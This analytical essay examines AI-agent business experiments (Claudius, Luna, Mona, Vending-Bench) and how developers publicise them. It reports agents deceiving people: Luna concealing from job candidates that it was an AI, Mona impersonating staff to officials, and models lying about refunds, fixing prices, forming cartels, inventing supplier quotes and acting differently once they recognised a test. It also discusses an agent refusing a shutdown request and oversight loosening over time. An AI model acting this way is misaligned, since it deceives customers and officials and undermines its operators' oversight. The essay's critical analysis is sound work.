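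DeepMind also kept AlphaGo playing. Around New Year 2017, an improved version played 60 fast online games against leading professionals and won them all. In May it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. DeepMind then retired it from competition and released 50 games that the program had played against itself. A second *Nature* paper that October described a version that learned without human games and beat the version that had played in Seoul 100–0.

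DeepMind retired AlphaGo at a high point, as IBM had done with Deep Blue, and never sold it or let the public play it. This retirement harmed the evidence much less because the papers were detailed enough for others to reproduce the approach. Volunteers built an open-source program, Leela Zero, from the published design, and Facebook released another that beat strong professionals. Sceptics in 2018 could therefore test the idea behind AlphaGo without Google's help.

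OpenAI went further in letting strangers play against its system. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, which controlled a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in front of an audience in San Francisco. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Two games could have hidden a weakness that a determined opponent would find, so thousands of games against people looking for one gave a much better estimate of the system's strength.

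The public games had limits too. OpenAI restricted OpenAI Five's games to 17 of Dota's more than 100 characters. The company published a technical paper in December 2019 and did not sell a Dota program. It may have gained in other ways, since Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI three months after the match, but it is impossible to say how much the game contributed to that investment.

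### Motive and quality

Research done partly for publicity can still be good. DeepMind wanted an audience for AlphaGo, and it also produced two papers that changed its field. IBM cared a great deal about the coverage of Deep Blue, but the team still left a detailed account that other engineers could learn from. The experiments by Anthropic and Andon Labs should likewise not be dismissed as poor research just because they may also serve as publicity.

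Critics can reply that a shop lacks the fixed rules and indisputable winner of Go, chess or Dota. Whether Claudius made money depends on who bears the rent and labour costs, how often staff rescue it and which month the operator writes up. A motive to please an audience can therefore distort the results of a field experiment more than those of a game, so it makes sense to look closely at how the operator behaved.

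The four showcases suggest four questions to ask about a demonstration. The first is whether the operator published enough for a competent outsider to understand the system and rebuild it, as DeepMind did. The second is whether the operator ran the demonstration again when it could have lost. The third is whether people the company did not choose could try the system, as the public could with OpenAI Five. The fourth is how close the demonstration was to a product. The operator has a stronger motive to impress when the two are close, but buying the product on the strength of the show is riskier when they are far apart, as with Watson.

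Project Vend does moderately well on publication. Within months, Anthropic explained the set-up, admitted that it had misled the agent, Claudius, about some of its circumstances, and said that it did not understand why Claudius had claimed to be human. But these are company reports, not reviewed papers. Anthropic could easily have included the agent's starting balance and the hourly price of labour, but the instructions printed in the June 2025 report have placeholders for both, so a reader cannot reconstruct the shop's accounts.

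Anthropic has a better record than IBM of repeating its experiments. It could have stopped after the first shop, which gave it a popular story and a list of promising fixes, but it ran a second phase and then the *Journal* trial, so it was willing to risk more failures. Because the conditions changed each time, these trials cannot show how reliably any one version of Claudius performs.

Outsiders could test the agent, but their access was limited. Joe Wilkins reported for Futurism that outside reporters did their best to break it until the team in charge shut it down after three weeks. Nobody outside IBM got that kind of freedom with Deep Blue. Still, Anthropic chose the newspaper, and the public could only read about the result. Anyone can pay to use the underlying model, but not with the instructions and tools that made it Claudius. OpenAI's example suggests a cheap remedy, which is to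 open a copy of the shop with pretend money and let strangers try to bankrupt it.

Project Vend is the closest of these cases to a product. Deep Blue was a one-off, although IBM built it on a line of computers that it sold, and nobody could buy AlphaGo. Claudius ran on a model that Anthropic was selling to businesses at the time. The June report made part of the case for buying it, arguing that an AI manager need not be perfect, only competitive with a person and in some cases cheaper. That is a good reason to read Anthropic's optimism with care. But the failures are also more useful to buyers than Deep Blue's games were, because a business that uses the same model to deal with its own customers may find that it hands out discounts just as readily.

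## The case that the experiments make autonomous agents seem normal

An experiment can be sound research and good advertising and still lead people to accept something they would earlier have questioned. The charge of normalisation has three versions. The first is that the public gets used to agents that hold money and manage people. The second is that the organisations running agents get used to watching them less. The third is that when operators say AI-run businesses are coming anyway, people discuss how to live with them rather than whether to have them.

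Any of these could be true without the others. Surveys could show whether the public is changing its mind, and records of human intervention could show whether supervision is becoming less strict. The experiments have also affected job candidates, shop staff, suppliers and officials, among others. Their treatment matters for its own sake, and because readers of these stories may infer from it what an AI employer is allowed to do.

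### Job candidates and staff at Andon Market

When Andon Labs let its agent Luna hire staff for a shop in San Francisco, Luna advertised the jobs online and interviewed about 20 people by voice call. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, according to News Anyway, though Petersson told Good Morning America that Luna made some offers after about three minutes. Luna did not always say that it was an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that leading with this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", Observer reported.

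Candidates who asked seem to have got a truthful answer. When one remarked that Luna's camera was off, Luna said that it was an AI and had no face. Felix Johnson, who was hired, asked whether he would speak to a human at any point in the process, and Luna said no, according to SFist. Johnson had been wary of AI recruitment scams and came away impressed but "a little jarred", as Moneywise quoted him.

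Luna had a poor reason for keeping quiet. Whether to work under an AI manager is a choice about one's own working life, and candidates can make it only if they know the manager is an AI. The founders told Good Morning America that they observed the hiring and did not intervene. This gave them a cleaner test of what the agent would do unprompted, but it also makes the company responsible for what candidates had to find out for themselves.

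Andon Labs' main reply is that its workers are safe. It promises them guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections, and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. It then added "For now" in the launch post, as Lichtenberg noted in Fortune (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). These protections are better than many shop workers get, but they don't cover the candidates Luna turned down, who also gave their time to the experiment.

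Someone also needs to check whether the promised wages are fair. According to SUCCESS, Luna set female employees' pay $2 an hour lower than that of a man it hired. With so few workers, the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as experience, but an ordinary employer would have to give one. Luna also reviewed security camera footage, saw a worker looking at a phone during a slow hour, and tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook.

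### Who dismissed the worker

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee, the first case it knew of. TIME had the exclusive, and Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) presented the story as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) called the firing an apparent milestone in AI's move from workplace tool to workplace boss.

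The events in the logs are less dramatic. Luna had written a handbook that allowed a written warning for three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and reduced hours or dismissal for further lateness. It then lost track of the handbook. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. When Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules, it found them and proposed a verbal warning. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, Luna wrote that the case did not yet call for termination because no formal step was on file.

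A staff member then told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already happened offline, and asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this message, and suggested that a human tell the worker in a conversation. According to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, Petersson admitted to TIME that the question was leading and signalled the outcome he wanted.

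More accurately, people at Andon Labs suggested the dismissal and the agent, Luna, agreed. To its credit, the company published the logs that show this and wrote that Luna had needed a nudge. But far more people will have seen the announcement than the logs. They may now believe that an AI manager has fired someone on its own judgment, and may get used to the idea before any AI manager has fully done so.

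Accounts also differ on whether Luna had warned the worker. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* describes months of repeated warnings and extra training, while Mint reports that Luna at first excused every incident. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models and said most would have made the same decision. If the replay included the leading question, however, the result partly reflects how easily such a question influences the models' answers.

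The co-workers who spoke to reporters were not especially alarmed by the dismissal. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Another agreed that a human would have acted sooner, but told TIME he hoped AI managers would not become common. Both still worked at the shop when they spoke.

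The case also appears in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), classes the event as an incident because of the financial harm to the store. Its text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and hired two baristas. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, told the news agency AFP that the pay was good but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his requests for leave and often asked him to pay for supplies up front, according to Swissinfo's *Estocolmo faz experimento com cafeteria totalmente gerida por IA*. He was more positive in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, where he called Mona a surprisingly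 good boss who let him speak freely and add his own items to the menu, and said the job was better than his jobs at other cafés.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a manager that never sleeps and forgets what it has agreed to can also be friendly and easy to argue with. But the staff have to deal with its mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off.

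Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told AFP that Mona had offered a good wage and that the company would have stepped in otherwise. The baristas therefore had a minimum level of pay that did not depend on the agent. A café owner who bought similar software to save money might not provide one.

Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the café had also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. The claim rests on his word, and Lichtenberg does not report what the inspectors examined. If they looked at the kitchen and the paperwork, passing is weak evidence about night messages or forgotten leave. Fortune still presented it as one of the most striking moments in the company's progress, so readers may have taken a routine check for official approval of AI management.

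Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, compared the café to opening Pandora's box. In an Associated Press story carried by the Slovak site Topky (*TAKÝTO podnik ste ešte nevideli*), he asked who would be responsible if a customer got food poisoning. Andon Labs, which signed the lease and has a reputation to protect, would probably be responsible. The question would be harder to answer if the owner were a shell company with no staff and the agent had made every decision about the food.

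### People who never agreed to take part

Mona's mistakes affected people who neither worked at the café nor chose to visit it. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to correct an order. According to Observer, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee in an application for an alcohol licence because it expected officials to give a human priority. PYMNTS reports that Mona used two employees' identities in emails to regulators.

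The programmer Willison objected that experiments are unethical if they take time from people who have not opted in. He recalled the AI Village, whose agents in December 2025 angered Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go, by emailing him unrequested thanks as an "act of kindness". Willison thought the café was worse because people can delete an unwanted email, but a supplier has to sort out a wrong order and a police officer has to read the application.

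Each of these intrusions was small, but an agent can send a thousand emails about as easily as one. The recipients are the ones who spend time dealing with them, so the operator has little reason to notice the burden. If many companies ran agents like Mona, a permit office could spend much of its day on applications that no person had read before they were sent.

Willison wants a human operator to approve any outbound action that affects other people. Under that rule, Andon Labs would still have a log of every message the agent tried to send, and would lose only the strangers' reactions, which it never had permission to collect. The company might answer that an agent that needs approval is no longer running the café, but this overstates what the experiment would lose.

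### What rules for research on people would have required

Andon Labs describes the shop as a "controlled experiment", so it is fair to compare the shop with ordinary standards for experiments on people. In the United States, those standards come mainly from the Common Rule, a federal policy for research that the government conducts or funds. It covers living people if a researcher interacts with them to collect information about them. Normally, an independent board must review the plan, and participants must consent after learning the purpose, the foreseeable risks and their right to leave without penalty.

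Private money pays for Andon Market and the AI Village, so the Common Rule probably binds neither. Facebook was in a similar position in 2012, when it altered what 689,003 users saw to test whether emotions spread through their feeds. A scientific journal published the results in 2014. After readers protested, the journal expressed concern about the lack of consent but noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

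A review board would probably have required changes to Luna's interviews. Boards can let researchers withhold information if the risk is minimal and the study would not work otherwise, but they usually require researchers to explain this to participants later. Andon Labs could have argued that it had to keep quiet to see whether Luna would disclose that it was an AI. But the company could have seen that in the first few minutes of each call, and a person could then have told the candidate before they accepted an offer.

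The staff are a harder case because they know they are part of an experiment but cannot freely withdraw from it, since it is also their job. A board might have asked the company to offer a human manager to anyone who wanted one, or to keep paying people who left. Suppliers and officials might get no protection, because the rule covers them only if the researchers are collecting information about them. Willison's approval step would protect them whether or not anyone is studying their replies.

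### Whether oversight is loosening

Organisations, like the public, can come to see a risk as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which was not supposed to happen. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan argued that the standard shifted a little after each success, until the people applying it no longer saw how far it had moved, and that this could happen without anyone breaking a rule or acting recklessly.

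This kind of drift seems likely with AI agents, because they work well most of the time and checking them is tedious. The manual checks that Andon Labs described in 2025 depended on a small network. The company has since added a shop and a café, and AFP put the company's staff at ten. A guardrail system now compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts people when Luna breaks a rule. The software may catch problems that a tired reader would miss, but it does not alert anyone to problems that the instructions don't cover.

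The company openly wants fewer people involved. Its Y Combinator profile advertises autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". Petersson told Fortune that within six months the vending machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. Vaughan's account would predict that people stop looking closely at that point. He also advised large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of their business to find out how far they were from "being completely replaced", which is a cautious design if the copy cannot affect the real business.

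Before the conference where Petersson made these remarks, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried out an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. One of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. This could be the right behaviour, since a customer should not be able to close a shop by asking. But an operator must be able to close it, and people who hear the exchange as an amusing story could easily miss the difference between a customer's request and an operator's.

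All this shows that Andon Labs intends to supervise less, but not that its standards have slipped. In the cases that reached the press, its staff were still reviewing the important decisions. The company's response to the false identities Mona gave officials would be a good test. If it tightened its controls afterwards, it behaved as Vaughan would hope. Treating the episode as just another funny story, like the eggs and the 6,000 napkins, would be an early sign of the drift she described. A dated record of every safeguard the company relaxed, with the reasons, would help outsiders see whether its standards are slipping.

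### "Coming regardless"

Andon Labs says AI-run businesses are "coming regardless", and Petersson has given rough dates for them. He told Fortune that AI could run a vending business now, a company like Walmart in two years and health care in perhaps five. He expects companies to be "run completely by AI" and to employ humans.

"Regardless" is reasonable as a claim about one startup's influence. If Andon Labs closed tomorrow, developers would keep improving agents and other companies would keep trying them. But the word also covers choices that other people have yet to make. Whether a chain of shops puts an agent in charge of its staff depends on its directors, its insurers, the law, and whether people will work and shop there, and none of these is settled. A forecast that others will do something is a good reason to prepare for it, but it doesn't show that they should do it or that nobody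 can stop them.

Petersson's company also has a stake in the forecast, because it hopes to build autonomous organisations and gains if people think they are only a matter of time. "Our vision is to automate everything", he said on a podcast that Observer quoted. Some of the coverage encourages this view. In *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Sherwood News asked Luna about union busting and whether an AI deserves to be paid. The interview is funny, but it also treats a piece of software the way a business reporter would treat an executive.

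The founders sometimes treat the question as open. Backlund told an interviewer that they wanted people to form an opinion about this future, including whether "it's something we even want". Petersson told TIME that developers were training models to be more ruthless, and that humans might not want to live in a world where such models could fire people. These statements weaken the charge that the company hides the choice, although it has not said what it would do if the public rejected this future.

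There is also a serious argument for running trials early. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, pointed out in 1980 that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are still unknown and hard to change once they are obvious. An agent that forgets people's leave does far less harm in a café with two baristas than in a chain with 10,000 workers, so the café is a better place to discover the problem. But the argument works only if somebody uses the lesson before large employers adopt such agents, for example by writing a rule about when an AI manager may contact staff. If a trial produces only stories, people get used to AI managers without being any better protected.

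### Whether exposure makes people more accepting

The claim about the public is the easiest to test, but the evidence comes mostly from other technologies. In a 2018 study by Zhigang Xu and colleagues, about 300 students rated an automated car as more trustworthy and more useful after riding in it. This supports the idea that direct experience makes people more accepting of a technology, at least when the experience is good.

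Visible failures can instead make people more wary of autonomous systems. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring, after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who watched a forecasting algorithm make errors became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. Concern has also grown as AI has become more familiar. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025.

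These results support the operators' reply that showing failures in public may make people more careful. The experience of two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division also supports it. They tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June, but The Next Web reports that Luna was offline and the employee had no authority to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. The visitors concluded that capability and reliability are different.

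Comic failures may affect readers differently from a fatal crash, though. A story about a thousand toilet seat covers can make the agent look incompetent to readers and still familiarize them with the idea of an AI manager. They might trust the agent less but also object less to AI managers, and a survey that measured only trust would miss the drop in objections.

The café's trade is weak evidence that acceptance has not spread far. AFP reported that the café had 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week. By November it was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), and on many days the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings. People seem to have come out of curiosity and not become regulars, though they may have preferred the coffee elsewhere.

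A randomised survey could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit people who had never heard of the experiments and assign them at random to read a typical news story about Luna, an account that listed every human intervention, or a story about an ordinary shop. They would ask everyone before reading, just afterwards and three months later whether a company should let an AI hire, dismiss or spend money without a person's approval. They would also ask whether people thought society could still refuse such arrangements, to test the effect of calling them inevitable.

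The survey would need to be large, because one article is unlikely to change many people's minds. Each group would need about 1,400 people for the survey to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 30% to 35%. If the news story raised approval and the fuller account did not, the problem would be how operators and reporters describe the experiments, and publishing the interventions would be an easy remedy. If both raised approval for months, the experiments themselves would be making autonomous agents seem normal, even when reported candidly.

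## Whether developers use the results to sell their models

Businesses choosing which model to pay for are a more immediate audience for developers than the public reading about Luna and Claudius. Developers address these buyers most directly when they release a model, with a launch post, a table of benchmark scores and usually a system card. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, has featured in launches since July 2025.

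### From Grok 4 to Gemini 4

xAI introduced Grok 4 on a livestream, and one of the demonstrations was the model's result on Vending-Bench. R&D World, which printed the evaluator's name as "Handle Labs", reported that Grok had doubled its rivals' net worth. Elon Musk joked that this would pay for xAI's chips: "We just need a million vending machines and make $4.7 billion a year." The claim of doubling was accurate. Grok 4 averaged $4,694.15 against $2,077.41 for Claude Opus 4, according to Aigazine's *Grok 4 Holds #1 Spot with $4,694 Lead*.

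Buyers had little other information that day. Willison could not find xAI's own written version of the launch benchmarks. xAI also released the model without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so there was no system card in which it could have disclosed whether Grok had earned any of its money by cheating customers.

That November, Google wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Gemini 3 Pro topped the leaderboard of the newer version, Vending-Bench 2. Google took this as a sign that the model could plan far ahead without losing track of its task. Gemini 3 Pro made an average of $5,478.16, nearly ten times what Gemini 2.5 Pro had made, according to VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3 claiming the lead in math, science, multimodal*. Sherwood News called the sum pretty poor compared with the $63,000 that Andon Labs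 expects from a good strategy.

Anthropic publicized its Vending-Bench 2 result less when it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although the model averaged $8,017.59, about 46% more than Gemini 3 Pro. In its launch text, *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company named four other benchmarks near the top and included this one only in a chart of "long-term coherence", the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It also claimed that the model had "low rates of misaligned behavior across safety evaluations". But Andon Labs, as quoted by Inc., found that Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models", including fixing prices and lying to customers about refunds.

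The launch text leaves that out, but in the system card's safety findings Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to deceive other participants when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. The card also has a short section on Vending-Bench 2 among its capability results. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, listed the vending runs under "overly agentic" behavior that Anthropic had noted. The reassuring claim and the worrying finding are compatible, because a safety audit averages over many situations, while Vending-Bench puts the model in a situation where cheating is profitable. But a buyer who used the model as a purchasing agent would put it in much the same situation.

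Later that month Anthropic used the benchmark more openly. Its launch text for Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a contest between models in which Sonnet spent ten simulated months investing heavily in capacity, then switched to making a profit and finished well ahead. In solo runs, Sonnet averaged $7,204, less than Opus 4.6, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also cited results from the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that on April 23, the day GPT-5.5 came out, he posted on X that it had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Unlike earlier launch announcements, his post mentioned bad conduct, but only a competitor's. His praise for his own model had some basis,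 since Andon Labs later confirmed in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

Anthropic's next releases show how much its safety claims and Andon Labs' findings can differ. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 made less money than Opus 4.7 but behaved better, and that price-fixing was the only earlier misconduct that remained. In a post collected by the site Backlist, Petersson wrote that Anthropic's system card explained the weaker result, and that one cause was poor resistance to adversarial agents. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deceptive negotiating returned with Fable 5 in June.

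In July, Anthropic presented Claude Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Five days later, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, the news site RuntimeWire reported that the model had colluded with rival agents. Opus 5 led the solo ranking at the time with $11,182, a figure that Vending Times had attributed to a contest between models. Anthropic's announcement would not have led readers to expect Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its contests.

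Google DeepMind's latest figures, on its Gemini 4 page, are the largest: $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon, $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The two rivals' scores match Andon Labs' figures to the dollar, so Carbon's score probably comes from Andon Labs too. Google does not state the number of runs or describe how Carbon behaved in them.

### Selective quotation in eight launches

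A developer that quotes a benchmark only when its model wins misleads buyers, even if every figure is correct. The table below compares eight launches, using average scores from solo play, usually over five runs.

| Model and launch | Score | Led the solo ranking? | Use at launch | Bad conduct in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | $4,694 | Yes | Shown on the livestream | No safety report at launch |
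| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | $5,478 | Yes | Quoted in the launch post | Launch post mentions none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $8,018 | Yes | Chart in the launch post; section in the system card | In the system card and Andon Labs' findings |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | $7,204 | No | Launch post quoted a contest it won | Launch post mentions none |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $7,524 | No | Altman quoted a contest it won | Altman described the rival's |
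| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | $9,047 | No | Missing from xAI's table | No result quoted |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026 | $16,484 | Yes | In Google's table | Google's page mentions none |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, late 2026 | $14,549 | No | In Google's table, beside two models it beat | Google's page mentions none |

All four models that led the ranking had their result quoted or charted at launch. Three of the four that trailed also appeared in launch publicity, but in comparisons they won. This pattern is consistent with selective quotation, but eight launches are a small sample, given that Andon Labs' leaderboard listed 63 models in September 2026. The sample also leans towards launches that used the benchmark, because those that ignored it leave less evidence to find.

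GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. In Andon Labs' tests, it beat Opus 4.7 in competition but averaged about $3,400 less when each model ran alone. Altman cited the competition in a post that would have left readers thinking GPT-5.5 was simply the better shopkeeper. The solo test is closer to the position of a business with the only machine in the building.

The choice of rivals can have the same effect. In Google's table, Gemini 4 Hydrogen is thousands of dollars ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. The table leaves out GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428 and would have made the vending row nearly a tie. Google may have wanted to compare models of a similar class, but price probably isn't why it left out GPT-6 Sol, since Andon Labs could run that model through a simulated year for $104.

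Other details count against the charge that developers systematically hide poor results. xAI left Vending-Bench out of its Grok 4.6 table, but it published ten other rows, and the model led only three of them by the Japanese site TIMEWELL's count. Google's table likewise shows Carbon losing to rivals on a coding benchmark and a computer-use benchmark. It also lists the $13,718 made by another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, next to GPT-6 Astra's higher score.

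A developer also can't keep a poor result secret if the evaluator publishes it. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that Opus 5.5 cost less and achieved some of Anthropic's highest scores yet. Two days later, Andon Labs announced that the model had made $9,235 over six runs, less than Opus 5, although it never joined a cartel. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, the AI commentator Maier (2026) praised Anthropic's launch page for comparing the new model with its predecessor and not with a weaker competitor, but complained that nobody outside the company could check the comparison. Andon Labs could check it on this narrow task, and got a different result. But a buyer would have had to know about the leaderboard and look for it.

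### What a buyer can learn from $16,484

Musk's joke about a million machines treats a simulated balance as income, and other people may do the same seriously. Gemini 4 Carbon started with $500 and finished the year with $16,484. That is a gain of $15,984, or about $44 a day, after the cost of stock and the machine's $2 daily fee.

A real owner would have more expenses than the simulated business, which pays nobody to restock the machine because the agent does it with a software tool. Paying a person $25 an hour to do the job for four hours a week would cost $5,200 a year and leave $10,784 before tax, repairs, insurance and the price of the machine. The model could be one of the smaller expenses. Andon Labs paid $810 in fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the three models whose costs it compared.

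The income is even less certain than the costs. Sales in the simulation depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week, and a real site could be far busier or quieter. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven office machines had taken a little over $14,000 in total, or about $2,000 each, in sales, not profit. They ran on older models, and many of their customers were trying to cheat them, so a buyer can't use their sales to work out how simulated income would convert to real income. But no real machine has yet earned enough to support the simulated figure.

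Some of the money may come from conduct that an owner could not permit. Claude Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices that it said its current supplier charged. The prices actually reflected discounts that the current supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched them. An owner who insisted on honest purchasing should expect a smaller balance, but a launch table doesn't show how much smaller.

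The score can also mislead in the other direction. In November 2026 the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went out of business, the model treated this as a set-up and placed only small orders. It missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. An agent that is cautious in a simulation might trade more boldly in a real shop, or it might be just as cautious with real suppliers.

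A buyer can safely draw conclusions about the models' relative ability at this one task. Carbon made $7,249 more than Opus 5.5, a gap several times larger than the margins Andon Labs prints beside its leading scores, so Carbon is very probably better at the simulation. But it led GPT-6 Astra by only $969, and the margin on Astra's score alone is $1,074 either way, so another set of runs could easily reverse their order. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.7 was even smaller, at $245.

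A model's worst result would be more useful to a small business than its average, because an owner has one shop and cannot spread the risk over five simulated years. Grok 4's lowest result, $3,333.28, is reassuring in a way its average is not, because every model in the original study had some runs that went badly wrong. Developers could easily add the lowest result to a launch table.

### Showcases that outsiders could take apart

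Developers also promote agents through software the agents have written, which outsiders can examine much more closely than a simulated business. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it introduced teams of agents that work on code in parallel. It also published a C compiler that a group of Claude agents had written. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to work on a compiler. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000, they wrote some 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Carlini also reported that the compiler relied on GCC, an established free compiler, for one step in starting Linux, and that its own tools for assembling the finished program were still unreliable. Even at its best, it produced less efficient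 programs than GCC did with every optimisation switched off.

Anthropic released the code, so programmers could test these statements. One soon reported that the compiler failed on "hello world", the short program taught first in most programming courses, because it could not find some standard files on his computer. The fault was minor, but a buyer would want to know about such faults, and a demonstration with Linux would not reveal them.

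In January 2026, Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, announced that its agents had built a web browser from scratch in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code. Programmers who downloaded the project found that many versions of it would not compile. They also found that "from scratch" was overstated, because the browser used existing libraries for important parts of the work, including reading the code of web pages. After repairs, Willison and others got the browser running, and it displayed real pages with obvious flaws.

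Inspecting the browser helped buyers and, in the end, Cursor, because it showed that the company had overstated what the agents did but also that the agents had produced something that worked. Buyers can learn little about quality from an impressive number such as a million lines of code or a simulated bank balance, but in this case people could examine the browser itself within days.

Nobody can check Carbon's $16,484 that way. Andon Labs publishes the agents' instructions and quotes revealing emails from some runs, which is more than most evaluators do. But outsiders would need the complete record of a run to see how much of the money came from shrewd buying and how much from invented quotes. If developers asked Andon Labs to release one full log for each score they advertise, buyers could check a vending result almost as closely as they checked the browser.

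### Ordinary practice

Developers can fairly reply that everyone in the industry quotes benchmarks and buyers expect it. Vending-Bench 2 is one of 17 rows in Google's table for Gemini 4 Carbon, among tests of coding, mathematics and security. One other row, Blueprint-Bench 2, also comes from Andon Labs. Few companies would choose a model because of its vending score, and it is unclear whether that score has ever won a customer. It would also be unreasonable to expect a launch post to cover every failure when the developer provides a system card for that.

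This reply is less convincing for a score in dollars. Most people understand that 54% on a coding test does not mean that a model can do 54% of a programmer's job, but $16,484 looks like a year's earnings. Unlike a mathematics score, a vending score also depends on how the agent behaved. If an agent made money by withholding customers' refunds, that money is part of the score, and a developer that advertises the score should say so in the same place.

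The field experiments are not sales material in the narrow sense that none of the launches in the table quoted a real shop's takings. The simulation suits a launch better because it gives every model the same task and produces a score that a developer can compare with its rivals' scores. Project Vend has no result for GPT or Gemini, and it lost money early on.

Field experiments can still help a developer indirectly by giving reporters something to compare a simulated score with. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* opened with Claudius at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the agent had bought a PlayStation and a live fish on its way to financial ruin. It then presented Opus 4.6's $8,000 as a major improvement. The article explained only after this comparison that the first test was real and the second simulated. Opus 4.6 did not have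 to deal with the newsroom full of people who had tried to bankrupt Claudius.

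## Whether stories of comic failure help the developer

Launch posts mostly quote results that favor the model, but Anthropic's best-known agent, Claudius, became famous for its failures. It sold metal cubes below cost, promised to turn up in a blazer and gave away a PlayStation. Anthropic either published these stories itself or invited a reporter to watch. Readers tend to take such stories as a sign of honesty because companies rarely volunteer embarrassing results, but the stories are a weaker sign if this kind of embarrassment helps the company.

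### The cubes, the payment account and the blazer

An employee jokingly asked Claudius for a cube of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, and colleagues soon wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the metal cost. Landymore's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known*, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that a sale of cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day. Claudius also charged $3 for Coke Zero even though staff could get it free from a fridge next to the shop, and it kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

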